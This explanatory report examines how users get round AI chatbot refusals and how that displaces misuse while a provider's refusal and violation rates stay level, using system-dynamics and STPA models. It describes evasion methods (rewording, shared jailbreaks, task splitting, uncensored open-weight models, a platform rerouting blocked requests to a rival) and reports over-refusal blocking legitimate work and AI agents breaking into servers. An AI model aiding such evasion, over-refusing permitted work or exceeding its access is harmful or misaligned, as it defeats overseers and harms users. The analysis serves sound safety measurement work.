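# User adaptation to AI refusals and the displacement of misuse

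## Refusals, violation rates and the claim that misuse is displaced

Companies that offer AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests, in whole or in part. A person who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini how to make methamphetamine, or for help planning a school shooting, will most likely read that this is illegal, harmful or against the company's rules. The companies also publish figures on how often their models refuse, and on how often the models answer requests they should have refused. Readers naturally take these figures as a measure of how much harm people do with the models.

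But people react to refusals. Some rephrase the request, some copy a prompt that worked for a stranger, and some switch to another company's model or download one that refuses nothing. If enough of them succeed, a provider's figures could stay level for years while the public obtains just as much harmful help as before. The claim is that refusals can set off a balancing loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start and counteracts the original change. The result is displacement, in which a safeguard moves misuse to another method, model or time instead of preventing it. Some misuse does move in this way, but how much is far less clear.

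### Where refusals come from

Models learn to refuse during training. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes large numbers of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse. The training is imperfect: some harmful requests get through, and users complain that models refuse innocuous ones. Chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so a model's response can vary from one try to the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined chat logs covering 15 models and found that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts, including exact duplicates.

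Providers then add filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains one kind, the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests and harmful outputs. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology. This counts as a partial refusal because the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. The user may not notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns only after public complaints.

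Behind the filters stand account bans. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT break off a violent conversation and may temporarily block an account that repeats the pattern, according to CHIP's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026). Anthropic bans on a large scale: Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million accounts for January to June 2026, against the 1.45 million that Anthropic gave for the half-year before. That is nearly eight times as many, but it would be a mistake to infer eight times the misuse. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from a country that Anthropic does not serve, and a single reseller can open thousands of accounts. (Some bans were also errors. Of 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded.)

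"Safeguard" covers all of these: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and bans.

### What a provider can see

ChatGPT and Claude are closed models. They run on computers their companies control, and users only send and receive text. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, and anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control how you deal with the helper and others let you take it home. Someone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, which makes it an uncensored model.

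A closed provider can usually read what its users ask and tie it to an account. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. Scientists and defence experts later checked the answers for accuracy and helpfulness. But providers can't see everything. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, which hides the content of their requests from the provider. Resellers put many strangers behind one login. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days.

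The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use the copies they run at home. No provider, open or closed, can follow a user who takes the same question to a rival's model. Nobody has a log that covers the whole ecosystem, meaning all the models a user could turn to, whether closed, open-weight or resold.

### Three things to count

The refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by all requests. If a chatbot receives 1,000 requests and refuses 20, its refusal rate is 2 percent. The figure means little unless one knows which requests were counted. It depends on who is asking in live traffic and on who wrote the prompts in a fixed test set. In live traffic, Kireyev found that Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of the opening messages that a moderation filter had given even a slight risk score. Among test sets, Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* pairs harmless prompts that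 sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, so a high refusal rate is bad on the harmless prompts and good on the unsafe ones.

The violation rate is the share of requests for which the provider's own checks find that the model gave help that the provider forbids. If a chatbot writes one fake bank email among 1,000 answers, and the checks catch it, the violation rate is 0.1 percent. Published figures of this kind mostly come from tests. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of a set of rule-breaking requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4, so the failure rates were 1.24 and 2.73 percent. Because every request in that set broke the rules, neither failure rate measures how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own tests, which it builds from cases that its models handled badly.

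These rates stay level in some cases but not in others. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor on the tests that measure them. But in September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Harmful assistance is help from a model that brings a person closer to completing a harmful task, and it is counted by task. Suppose a man wants an email that will trick pensioners out of their savings. He asks five times, the model refuses the first four times, and the fifth answer is good enough to send. This counts as five requests, four refusals, one harmful task and, if the checks are working, one violation. If all five answers had been usable drafts of the same email, they would still count as one harmful task.

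A single task can involve millions of requests. Anthropic found an app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps, where the personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Counting by request would record this one large scam as millions of answers that each look acceptable, and none of the published rates above is calculated by task.

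### The argument

With those terms in hand, the claim comes out as an argument with four premises.

1. Many refused users still want the help.
2. They have cheap ways to seek it.
3. Those ways give help of comparable use.
4. The rates of the platform that refused them do not register the change.

Therefore level rates on one platform can coexist with undiminished harm.

The word "can" makes this a modest conclusion. The stronger claim that harm has not fallen requires the first three premises to hold together for nearly all misuse. If, to use invented numbers, 80 percent of refused misusers still want the help, 80 percent of those find another route, and 80 percent of the routes deliver something as useful, then each premise looks well supported, but only about 51 percent of the misuse has moved.

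There is more evidence on whether refusals annoy users or make them leave than on whether refused users still want the help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that a flat refusal frustrated participants more than a refusal with an explanation, and that both frustrated them more than full compliance. Kireyev had enough data for 13 pairings of a model with a pool of users. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six it had no clear effect, though in one of those some users evidently retried. But the drop in messages doesn't show whether users lost interest or opened a rival chatbot.

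A user whose request is refused can still seek help in four ways. They can reword the request or send it again. They can use someone else's jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards are meant to refuse. They can split the task into requests that each look harmless, which is called task decomposition. Or they can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

That last route has become easy to find. The startup Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no", and Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that its latest product is an open-weight Chinese model with many of the usual safeguards removed. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that when Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models, 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had said he was a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm. So for many requests,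 users can find a model that will answer, and doing so takes little effort.

Comparable use looks like the weakest of the four premises, because the answer a user gets from another model may not be any good. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the British government commissioned, for the estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Last year's model is surely good enough to write a scam email, but the lag may be decisive in expert biology. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who used Claude for work on bird flu strains that adapt to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher sent thousands of messages over weeks to two of the weakest models on offer. Anthropic estimates that this yielded mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic is assessing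 its own safeguards here, and it would not necessarily know if the researcher was also using a competitor's model. Still, the case is consistent with a safeguard that moved a user to weaker models and reduced the help they got.

The same report also contains the clearest case for the premise that the rates cover only requests that reach the model. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not sold. The report does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The platform's developers had set it up to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later added a check that failed if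 any such request reached Claude. When a system like this diverts a request, Anthropic counts one fewer refusal, but the user still gets an answer from another model.

### Two halves that can come apart

The claim that misuse is displaced combines the statement that one platform's rates are level with the statement that total harmful assistance across the ecosystem has not fallen. Neither implies the other. The table uses invented monthly figures for a platform that tightens its safeguards.

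| Situation | Refusal rate | Violation rate | Harmful tasks on the platform | Harmful tasks elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Level rates, less harm | 2% | 0.1% | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Changed rates, same harm | 3% | 0.02% | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Level rates, same harm | 2% | 0.1% | 50 | 450 | 500 |

In the row where violation rates stay level and harm falls, the model gives as many forbidden answers as before, but they are shallower, similar to the clerical help in the bird flu case, and 150 tasks fail for good. In the row where rates change and harm stays the same, the provider can report an apparent success because violations have dropped by four fifths, but all 160 of the tasks it stopped have moved to other models. Only the bottom row matches the full claim.

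The bottom row matches the row for level rates and less harm in every column that the provider could fill in from its own records. The two rows differ only in what happened elsewhere. The displacement share measures this difference by dividing the extra harmful tasks that people complete elsewhere by the harmful tasks they no longer complete on the platform. It is 0 out of 150 in the row with less harm and 150 out of 150 in the bottom row.

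### Who adapts

The displacement share depends heavily on who is being refused, and the people who work around refusals are a mixed lot.

Many users who get around refusals are curious about what a model will say, or dislike being refused by a machine. The YouTuber PewDiePie has released an "uncensored" model for home computers. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* reports that he sees it as an assistant for email and calendars and says he drew the line at harm to people. Hobbyists like him raise counts of jailbreaks or downloads but directly add little or nothing to harmful assistance, though what they publish stays available to everyone else.

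Other users had a legitimate purpose and were refused by mistake. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude, but Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Anthropic knowingly accepted errors of this kind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says an update in August 2026 cut the biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing. If a doctor left in July because a question about lab results was blocked, Anthropic lost a customer but no misuse was displaced. Her departure would still change the platform's refusal rate, as would the update.

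Casual misusers would take harmful help if they got it on the first try, but they won't work hard for it. Refusals should affect them most, but this is hard to confirm because a person who gives up leaves no trace. Casual misusers also need little help to get past a refusal. NPR reports that someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another member recommended a tool for removing the guardrails.

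Determined criminals treat a refusal as a routine obstacle. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during their break-ins and, according to Anthropic, used one stolen key to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are not typical misuse, so they do not show how large the group of determined criminals is relative to the other groups.

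A single request seldom shows which group a user belongs to. The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons may have included a poisoner as well as novelists, toxicology students and bored teenagers.

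## User adaptation as a balancing loop

When cigarettes contain less nicotine, smokers light up more often, take longer drags and hold the smoke in longer. They still get their nicotine, but they take in more carcinogens. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, counts this as a case of policy resistance, the tendency of a system to respond to an intervention in ways that defeat it. Each smoker wants a certain dose and adjusts until they get it, whether or not they oppose the policy or even know about it. The claim that refusals merely displace misuse assumes that people who want harmful help from AI models behave in much the same way.

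### Loops and stocks

Sterman works in system dynamics, a field that Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s. It represents systems as diagrams of causes and effects, and often as computer simulations too. According to Sterman, everything such a system does over time comes from two types of feedback loop. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change. For example, NATO deployed more nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union built more, so NATO deployed more again. The smokers' loop is a balancing loop, which has a goal (here the dose). *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, describes balancing loops as approaching or holding an equilibrium.

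Each arrow in a diagram has a sign. A plus means that more of the cause produces more of the effect than there would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it produces less. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs, because a change that travels around it comes back reversed, and reinforcing if the number is even.

The diagrams also separate stocks, which accumulate, from flows, which fill and drain them. The standard example is a bathtub, and people are surprisingly bad at working out how the flows change the water level. When researchers showed graduate students at an elite business school the rates at which water ran in and out of a tub and asked them to draw the level over time, they scored 46 percent on average.

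It is easy to make the same mistake with misuse. The harmful help that people obtain in a month is a flow, while the jailbreaks in circulation are a stock that grows when users find new ones and shrinks when providers patch old ones. If a provider halves the rate at which people discover jailbreaks but still patches fewer than they find, the number of working jailbreaks will keep rising every month. Downloaded copies of open-weight models are a stock that barely shrinks, because nobody can recall them.

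### From refusal to workaround

Suppose a provider tightens its refusals. The effect on users runs through four links:

- Stricter refusals reduce the help that users obtain (minus).
- When users obtain less help, the gap between the help they want and the help they get widens (minus, because the two move in opposite directions).
- A wider gap leads users to put more effort into adapting (plus).
- More effort brings them more help (plus).

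Tighter refusals affect the loop from outside. The other three links form the loop, from help to gap to effort and back to help. The loop has one negative link, so it is balancing.

The link from effort to help is most plausible for simple requests, because it takes little effort to find a model that will answer them. The link from gap to effort is less certain. Sterman notes that pressure to achieve a goal increases a person's effort only until the goal looks impossible, at which point the person gets frustrated and gives up. If refusals work the same way, the link is positive for mild refusals and negative for firm ones, at least among casual misusers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and expresses concern about the highly motivated ones. This is expert judgement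 rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the drop in messages that Kireyev found after some refusals.

Users also have to notice the gap. Someone whom the provider switches to a weaker model without notice may never look further.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows what the loop would do if all its links held. The numbers are invented, and "help" here means harmful tasks completed per month with any model in the ecosystem. The rule is:

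help next month = help now + 0.3 × (help wanted − help now)

Each month users regain 30 percent of the help they are still missing. They keep what they have already regained, because a route stays open until somebody closes it. Modellers call this structure first-order negative feedback. *Generic Structures* (Albin, 1996), a teaching paper that Forrester supervised, uses it for cases as different as radioactive decay and a company shedding staff.

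Say that users want 100 tasks' worth of help a month and have been getting it, and a new safeguard cuts them to 50.

| Months after the cut | Users still want 100 | Users come to want only 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 56 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 82.9 | 63.1 |
| 6 | 94.1 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 99.3 | 69.7 |
| Eventually | 100 | 70 |

In the middle column the gap shrinks by 30 percent a month, so it halves about every two months, and after a year the safeguard has no visible effect. But the monthly shortfalls (50, then 35, then 24.5 and so on) add up to about 167 tasks, more than a month and a half of the original misuse. Those tasks never happened, unless the users saved them up and completed them later, which would count as displacement in time. Comparing only the month before the cut with the month a year later would miss this reduction.

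In the right-hand column, refusals have discouraged some people and total demand has fallen to 70. The loop works as before, at the same speed, but has a lower goal. Users regain 20 of the 50 tasks they lost, and the other 30 are lost permanently. If all 20 came from other companies' models, the displacement share would be 40 percent. A balancing loop can therefore run to completion and still leave most of the reduction in place, so showing that one exists is not enough to establish how much of the reduction lasts.

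The figure of 70 could also mean that users still want help with 100 tasks, but other models are only good enough for 70. Total help would follow the same path, but users would still be looking for help with the other 30. The release of a stronger open-weight model would show which explanation is right. Total help would jump if those users were still looking, and would barely change if they had lost interest.

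Jones (2013), in *Achilles Can Catch the Tortoise*, doubts that real people close gaps along a smooth curve like this one. An inventory manager who is 100 units short might order all 100 at once, or ten a week for ten weeks, but would not order a fixed fraction of the remaining shortage each week. The objection also applies to an individual misuser, who regains everything in one afternoon by downloading an uncensored model. But the curve can still describe many users together. If 30 percent of the users who are still blocked find a route each month, and each of them then gets everything they wanted, the total climbs just as it does in the table. That percentage should fall over time, though, because the people who adapt most easily will go first, so recovery would slow down more than the model predicts.

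### The provider's own loop

So far the provider has tightened its safeguards only once, but in practice providers keep tightening them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate. The developer collects jailbreaks that its output filters catch, that people report on the internet or that hackers submit for a bounty, and adds them to the training data for the model and the filters.

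This is a balancing loop as well. More working jailbreaks lead to more detections (plus), more detections lead to more patches (plus), and more patches leave fewer working jailbreaks (minus). Users and the provider therefore act on the same stock, the methods that still work, but want it at different levels. *Foundation 18*, a blog post on Meadows's account of policy resistance, describes the trap in general terms as two balancing loops that share a stock and have conflicting goals. When either side pushes, the other pushes back to compensate. The stock may end up roughly where it started, with both sides working much harder to keep it there.

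Neither users nor providers react immediately, though. A new prompt takes time to spread among users, and a provider needs time to find it, retrain and test. Sterman warns that such delays make systems oscillate, because people keep correcting a problem long after they have done enough to fix it.

Another invented example shows how. Suppose the two sides balance when 10 percent of harmful attempts on the platform succeed, and a new jailbreak lifts that to 20 percent. When the rate is above 10, the provider's patches remove half of the excess each month. When it is below 10, users' new methods restore half of the shortfall. If everyone reacts to the current rate, it settles quietly: 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25 and on towards 10. If everyone reacts to the rate of two months ago, it runs

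20, 20, 20, 15, 10, 5, 2.5, 2.5, 5, 8.75, 12.5, 15

over months 0 to 11. Nothing happens for two months because the jailbreak has not yet shown up in the data. By month 4 the rate is back at 10, which is where it ought to stop. But the provider is still rolling out patches in response to the 20 percent it measured in month 2, so the rate falls to 5, and then to 2.5. Users meanwhile are passing around fresh methods, and by month 11 the rate has climbed to 15. A test in month 6 would make the safeguards look excellent and a test in month 11 would make them look poor, though neither side has become any more skilled in between.

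The swings die down with these numbers, but they would grow from one round to the next if the corrections were 70 percent instead of half. Richardson (1995) found in *Chaos from Generic Structures* that a related habit, pushing harder the longer a gap persists, makes a balancing loop with a delay considerably less stable. A provider under public pressure is likely to do this after a scandal, adding filters before it knows whether the last ones have worked.

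### Telling the loop apart from its lookalikes

Level rates and undiminished harm could come about in other ways, and the difference matters because each calls for different evidence.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people make it a target. A developer that trains its model against a well-known set of harmful prompts may improve the model's score without making it much safer, even if users don't adapt. Replaying last year's real harmful requests, word for word, against this year's model can distinguish this problem from user adaptation. If the model still answers them while its published score has improved, the problem is the measure. If the model now refuses them and people are still getting as much harmful help as before, users have changed what they ask or where they ask it.

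Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected. Sterman gives the example of levees, which encouraged people to build on flood plains and so made the remaining floods cost more. The equivalent in AI would be a school that stops supervising its pupils' use of a chatbot because it has heard that the chatbot refuses dangerous questions. In this case the school changes its behaviour, whereas in the balancing loop the person who was refused does. Tightening refusals without announcing it should distinguish the two effects. The school can't feel safer because of a change it doesn't know about, but users who run into new refusals will still look for a way round them.

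An arms race is harder to distinguish from a balancing loop, because the users' loop and the provider's loop together contain one. Stricter refusals lead to less help, a wider gap, more effort by users and new jailbreaks, which the provider detects and answers with still stricter refusals. This path has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Strictness and effort can escalate together while the help that users obtain hardly changes, so effort is the better measure to track. If the provider tightens refusals once and stops, effort should fade as users get what they want. In an arms race, effort on both sides rises from one round to the next.

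A leak can also raise harm while a provider's refusal rate stays the same. If someone steals a model's parameters and posts them online, misuse rises and stays high, but refusals did not cause the increase. Timing distinguishes a leak from the balancing loop. After a leak, the rise follows the theft and is unrelated to any change in the provider's safeguards. In the loop, tightening safeguards more should push more users to workarounds, and relaxing them should bring some users back.

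All of these tests, apart from the replay of old requests, need information about users that a single provider lacks.

### The provider as controller

A system dynamics model needs numbers to produce a curve, and almost nobody has them for this loop. Safety engineers use a method that doesn't need them, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to look for ways a system can cause harm even though none of its parts has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept snapping, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator's software did not reproduce this dip, so pilots who were waiting for it braked longer and harder than they needed to. A stronger pedal would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the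 pilots lacked feedback.

STPA has four steps. First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and where the system's boundary lies. Second, they map who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they look for control actions that could lead to a loss. Fourth, they work out why somebody might take those actions.

The loss that refusals are meant to prevent is harm to someone through a task that a model helped to complete. The system's boundary is harder to define. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. For an AI provider, that means its own platform, and rival models are part of the environment, as wind is for a nuclear plant. The hazard is then that the provider's platform gives harmful help, and a refusal removes that hazard whatever the user does next. If the boundary includes the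 whole ecosystem, displaced misuse also counts as a hazard, but no one controls that system. Much of the disagreement about whether refusals work comes from this choice of boundary. A provider that reports fewer violations and a critic who points to uncensored models can both be right, because they are describing different systems.

If the system boundary is drawn at the platform, the provider is the controller, refusal is its control action, and misuse is the process it tries to control. The provider uses feedback from flagged requests, bug reports and appeals to form a process model, Leveson and Thomas's term for a controller's beliefs about what is happening. They stress that a control structure like this does not assume obedience, so it suits a case where users can ask elsewhere.

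Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, sorts unsafe control actions into four types, all of which occur with refusals.

| Type of unsafe action | Example with refusals |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The model writes the scam email |
| The controller acts, and the action causes a hazard | A filter blocks a company that is investigating a break-in |
| The action comes at the wrong time | A filter cuts off an answer after the user has read the useful part |
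| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A ban lapses while the fraud is still running, or a biology filter keeps blocking doctors long after the worry behind it has passed |

Displacement adds a difficult case to the second row. Suppose a refusal sends a dangerous user from a platform that keeps logs to a model on a home computer. The provider followed its own rules, but now nobody can see what the user is doing. Whether that is worse depends on how much weaker the model on the home computer is.

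The last step is to explain why the controller would go wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists false beliefs held by the controller and incorrect feedback among the typical causes. Displacement produces both. The provider flags fewer harmful requests because users are taking them elsewhere, as happened to the platform in the chikungunya case, and it concludes that misuse has fallen. Better detection on the provider's own servers would not correct this belief, because the missing information is on someone else's servers.

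This also suggests why another round of tightening might achieve less than hoped. Meadows ranked the places to intervene in a system, though she called her list a work in progress. She put numbers and standards, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, at the bottom. She ranked the strength of balancing loops higher, and the flow of information (who knows what) higher still.

STPA produces a map, not a simulation, so it can show that displacement might go unnoticed but not how much of it there is. There is also no single correct map. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee that it will find every hazard.

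### What others have modelled

No published STPA or system-dynamics study appears to model this loop, though one may well exist. STPA work on AI has mostly studied what happens inside the developer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI developer that uses coding agents in-house. Its system boundary is the developer, which excludes rival platforms, but its finding that slow monitoring can make an otherwise correct control action come too late to work also applies here. More generally, *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems, and *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) asks designers to trace how people and organisations adapt to a system and how that adaptation changes the system's behaviour.

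The closest formal model comes from economics. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the effect of withholding a powerful model instead of publishing its parameters. Sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute and have a fixed chance of finding one in any given period. Across many adversaries, this produces the same pattern as the worked example above, but much more slowly. In Commey's baseline the average wait is about 1.05 years, so users would close roughly 8 percent of the gap each month instead of 30. After a year, a cut from 100 to 50 would have recovered to about 81 instead of 99. For opportunistic users, who take what is easy to get, Commey considers a rate near zero, which would keep help close to 50.

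These rates are assumptions about advanced capabilities, and someone who wants a scam email will not wait a year. But in the model, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly people adapt and on who is being refused. When a person has several independent ways to find a substitute, the rates add up, so a provider that closes one of four equally good routes reduces that person's rate of finding a substitute by only a quarter.

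Commey's model does not represent the loop, for two reasons. Adversaries decide how hard to search by weighing the value of access against the burden of searching, and repeated refusals do not change their effort. The developer commits to a policy at the start and never tightens it in response to what users do. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, whereas the clerical help in the bird flu case falls somewhere in between.

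## Why one platform's refusal and violation rates can stay level

The balancing loop acts on harmful tasks, but providers count requests. When a person gives up, asks again or goes elsewhere, the number of requests changes differently from the number of completed tasks. Whether this changes the published rates depends on what those rates include.

### What goes into each rate

On live traffic, the denominator of both rates is all the requests users choose to send. Whoever calculates the refusal rate must also decide whether to count partial refusals. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One company could log that as a refusal and another as an answer. The rules for what a model refuses also change, so two models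 can have different refusal rates even when users send them the same requests. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that every user may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

The violation rate includes only the violations that the provider detects. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching (which compares files with known illegal ones) and user reports as ways to detect violations. Automated systems make mistakes, and people who use a chatbot to commit fraud are unlikely to report it for helping them. If the checks find 1,000 forbidden answers and miss another 1,000, the recorded rate is half the true one.

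The tester chooses the requests in a fixed test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's rules. The remainder is a violation rate for that set. OpenAI tests the model without ChatGPT's filters, so better filters would not improve the score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for comparing models, instead tests closed models through their companies' own services and open-weight models on local machines without classifiers. It defines the refusal rate as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so a perfect model would score 100 percent.

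A fixed test set has no users who can give up, try again or leave for a rival, so it can't measure adaptation. Level results on such a test are evidence only about how models behave, and even then the overall result can hide opposite changes in different areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on the standard safeguard tests as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. In long conversations, though, the newer model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

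Transparency pages mostly give counts. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and about sixteen times as many in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI warns that several of these reports may concern the same user or image. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without the number of requests in each period.

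YouTube comes closer to a live violation rate. Its violative view rate, in Google's *Transparency Report*, is the estimated share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Google samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. The rate fell from between 0.63 and 0.72 percent at the end of 2017 to between 0.16 and 0.18 percent three years later. From the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2024, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.14 percent.

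YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that sampling gives a fuller view of what the automated systems miss. Barnett (2021) reviewed the method for Google in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* and found it "thoroughly sensible". An AI company could sample answers in the same way, but it would need a large sample. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, a random sample of 10,000 answers contains about ten violations, and chance can easily make that five or fifteen.

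But YouTube's rate covers only YouTube. When a viewer moves to another site, their views drop out of both the count of forbidden-video views and the count of total views. Even if the rate stays level, views of forbidden videos double when total views double.

### Four ways adaptation affects the figures

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. It refuses 9,000 of the harmful requests and answers the other 1,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that the platform never refuses a harmless request, its checks find every forbidden answer, each harmful request is a separate task, and each answer to a harmful request completes that task. The refusal rate is 0.9 percent of all requests (90 percent by Artificial Analysis's definition), and the violation rate is 0.1 percent.

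The table changes one thing at a time.

| What users do | Refusal rate | Violation rate | Harmful tasks completed on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.90% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Take 3,000 harmful requests elsewhere | 0.63% | 0.07% | 700 |
| Send 3,000 retries, all unsuccessful | 1.20% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Reword 1,000 refused requests so that both the filters and the checks miss them | 0.80% | 0.10% | 2,000 |
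| Split 500 refused tasks into six harmless-looking requests each | 0.85% | 0.10% | 1,500 |

When users leave, both rates drop, whether or not those users find help elsewhere. The platform still refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, as long as the users who leave are typical. Users who leave may also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work, so each provider may record only its own part of the task.

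Retries add to the number of requests, and OpenAI has built one kind into its products. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because they also get in the way of legitimate users, OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex rerun a blocked prompt on a less capable model. If that model answers, a single task produces both a refusal and an answer. This is sensible for ordinary programmers, but when a misuser gets something useful from the weaker model, the misuse has moved from one OpenAI model to another.

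Rewording distorts the figures most. If the same classifier both blocks requests and counts violations, or if separate classifiers for the two tasks were trained on the same examples, a request that gets past the filter will probably go uncounted too. In the table, misuse on the platform doubles while the violation rate stays level and the refusal rate falls.

Splitting a task also adds harmless-looking requests to the denominator of both rates. Providers can partly counter this by looking at more than one message. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. But this can't help if the other pieces of the task went to another company.

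### Level rates with fewer completed tasks

These effects push the rates in different directions, so they can cancel out. Suppose the platform receives 10,000 harmful requests, refuses 9,000 and answers 1,000, then tightens its safeguards. Users take 3,000 harmful requests elsewhere, and those who stay send 3,000 retries, worded just persuasively enough to offset the stricter safeguards. The platform again refuses 9,000 requests and answers 1,000. The answers are less useful than before, however, and some people need two or three to finish a task that used to take one.

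| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Answered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusal rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Violation rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful tasks completed on the platform | 1,000 | 600 |

The provider would report the same two rates in both months. People now complete 400 fewer harmful tasks on its platform, but the change in the total depends on how many more they complete on other platforms. If they complete 100 more there, the total falls by 300. If they complete 400 more, it doesn't change. If they complete 900 more, the tighter safeguards have raised the total by 500.

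"Extra" means tasks that people completed elsewhere only because of the change. The platform was already refusing 9,000 requests a month before the change, and many of the users who made those requests had presumably found another model long before.

If only the people behind the 3,000 departed requests look elsewhere, about 13 percent of those requests must succeed for the total to reach 400. That is only slightly higher than the 10 percent chance of success they had on the original platform. A model that refuses almost nothing could easily beat that, provided its answers are good enough for the task. But most of the 3,000 may have lost interest. The displacement share depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

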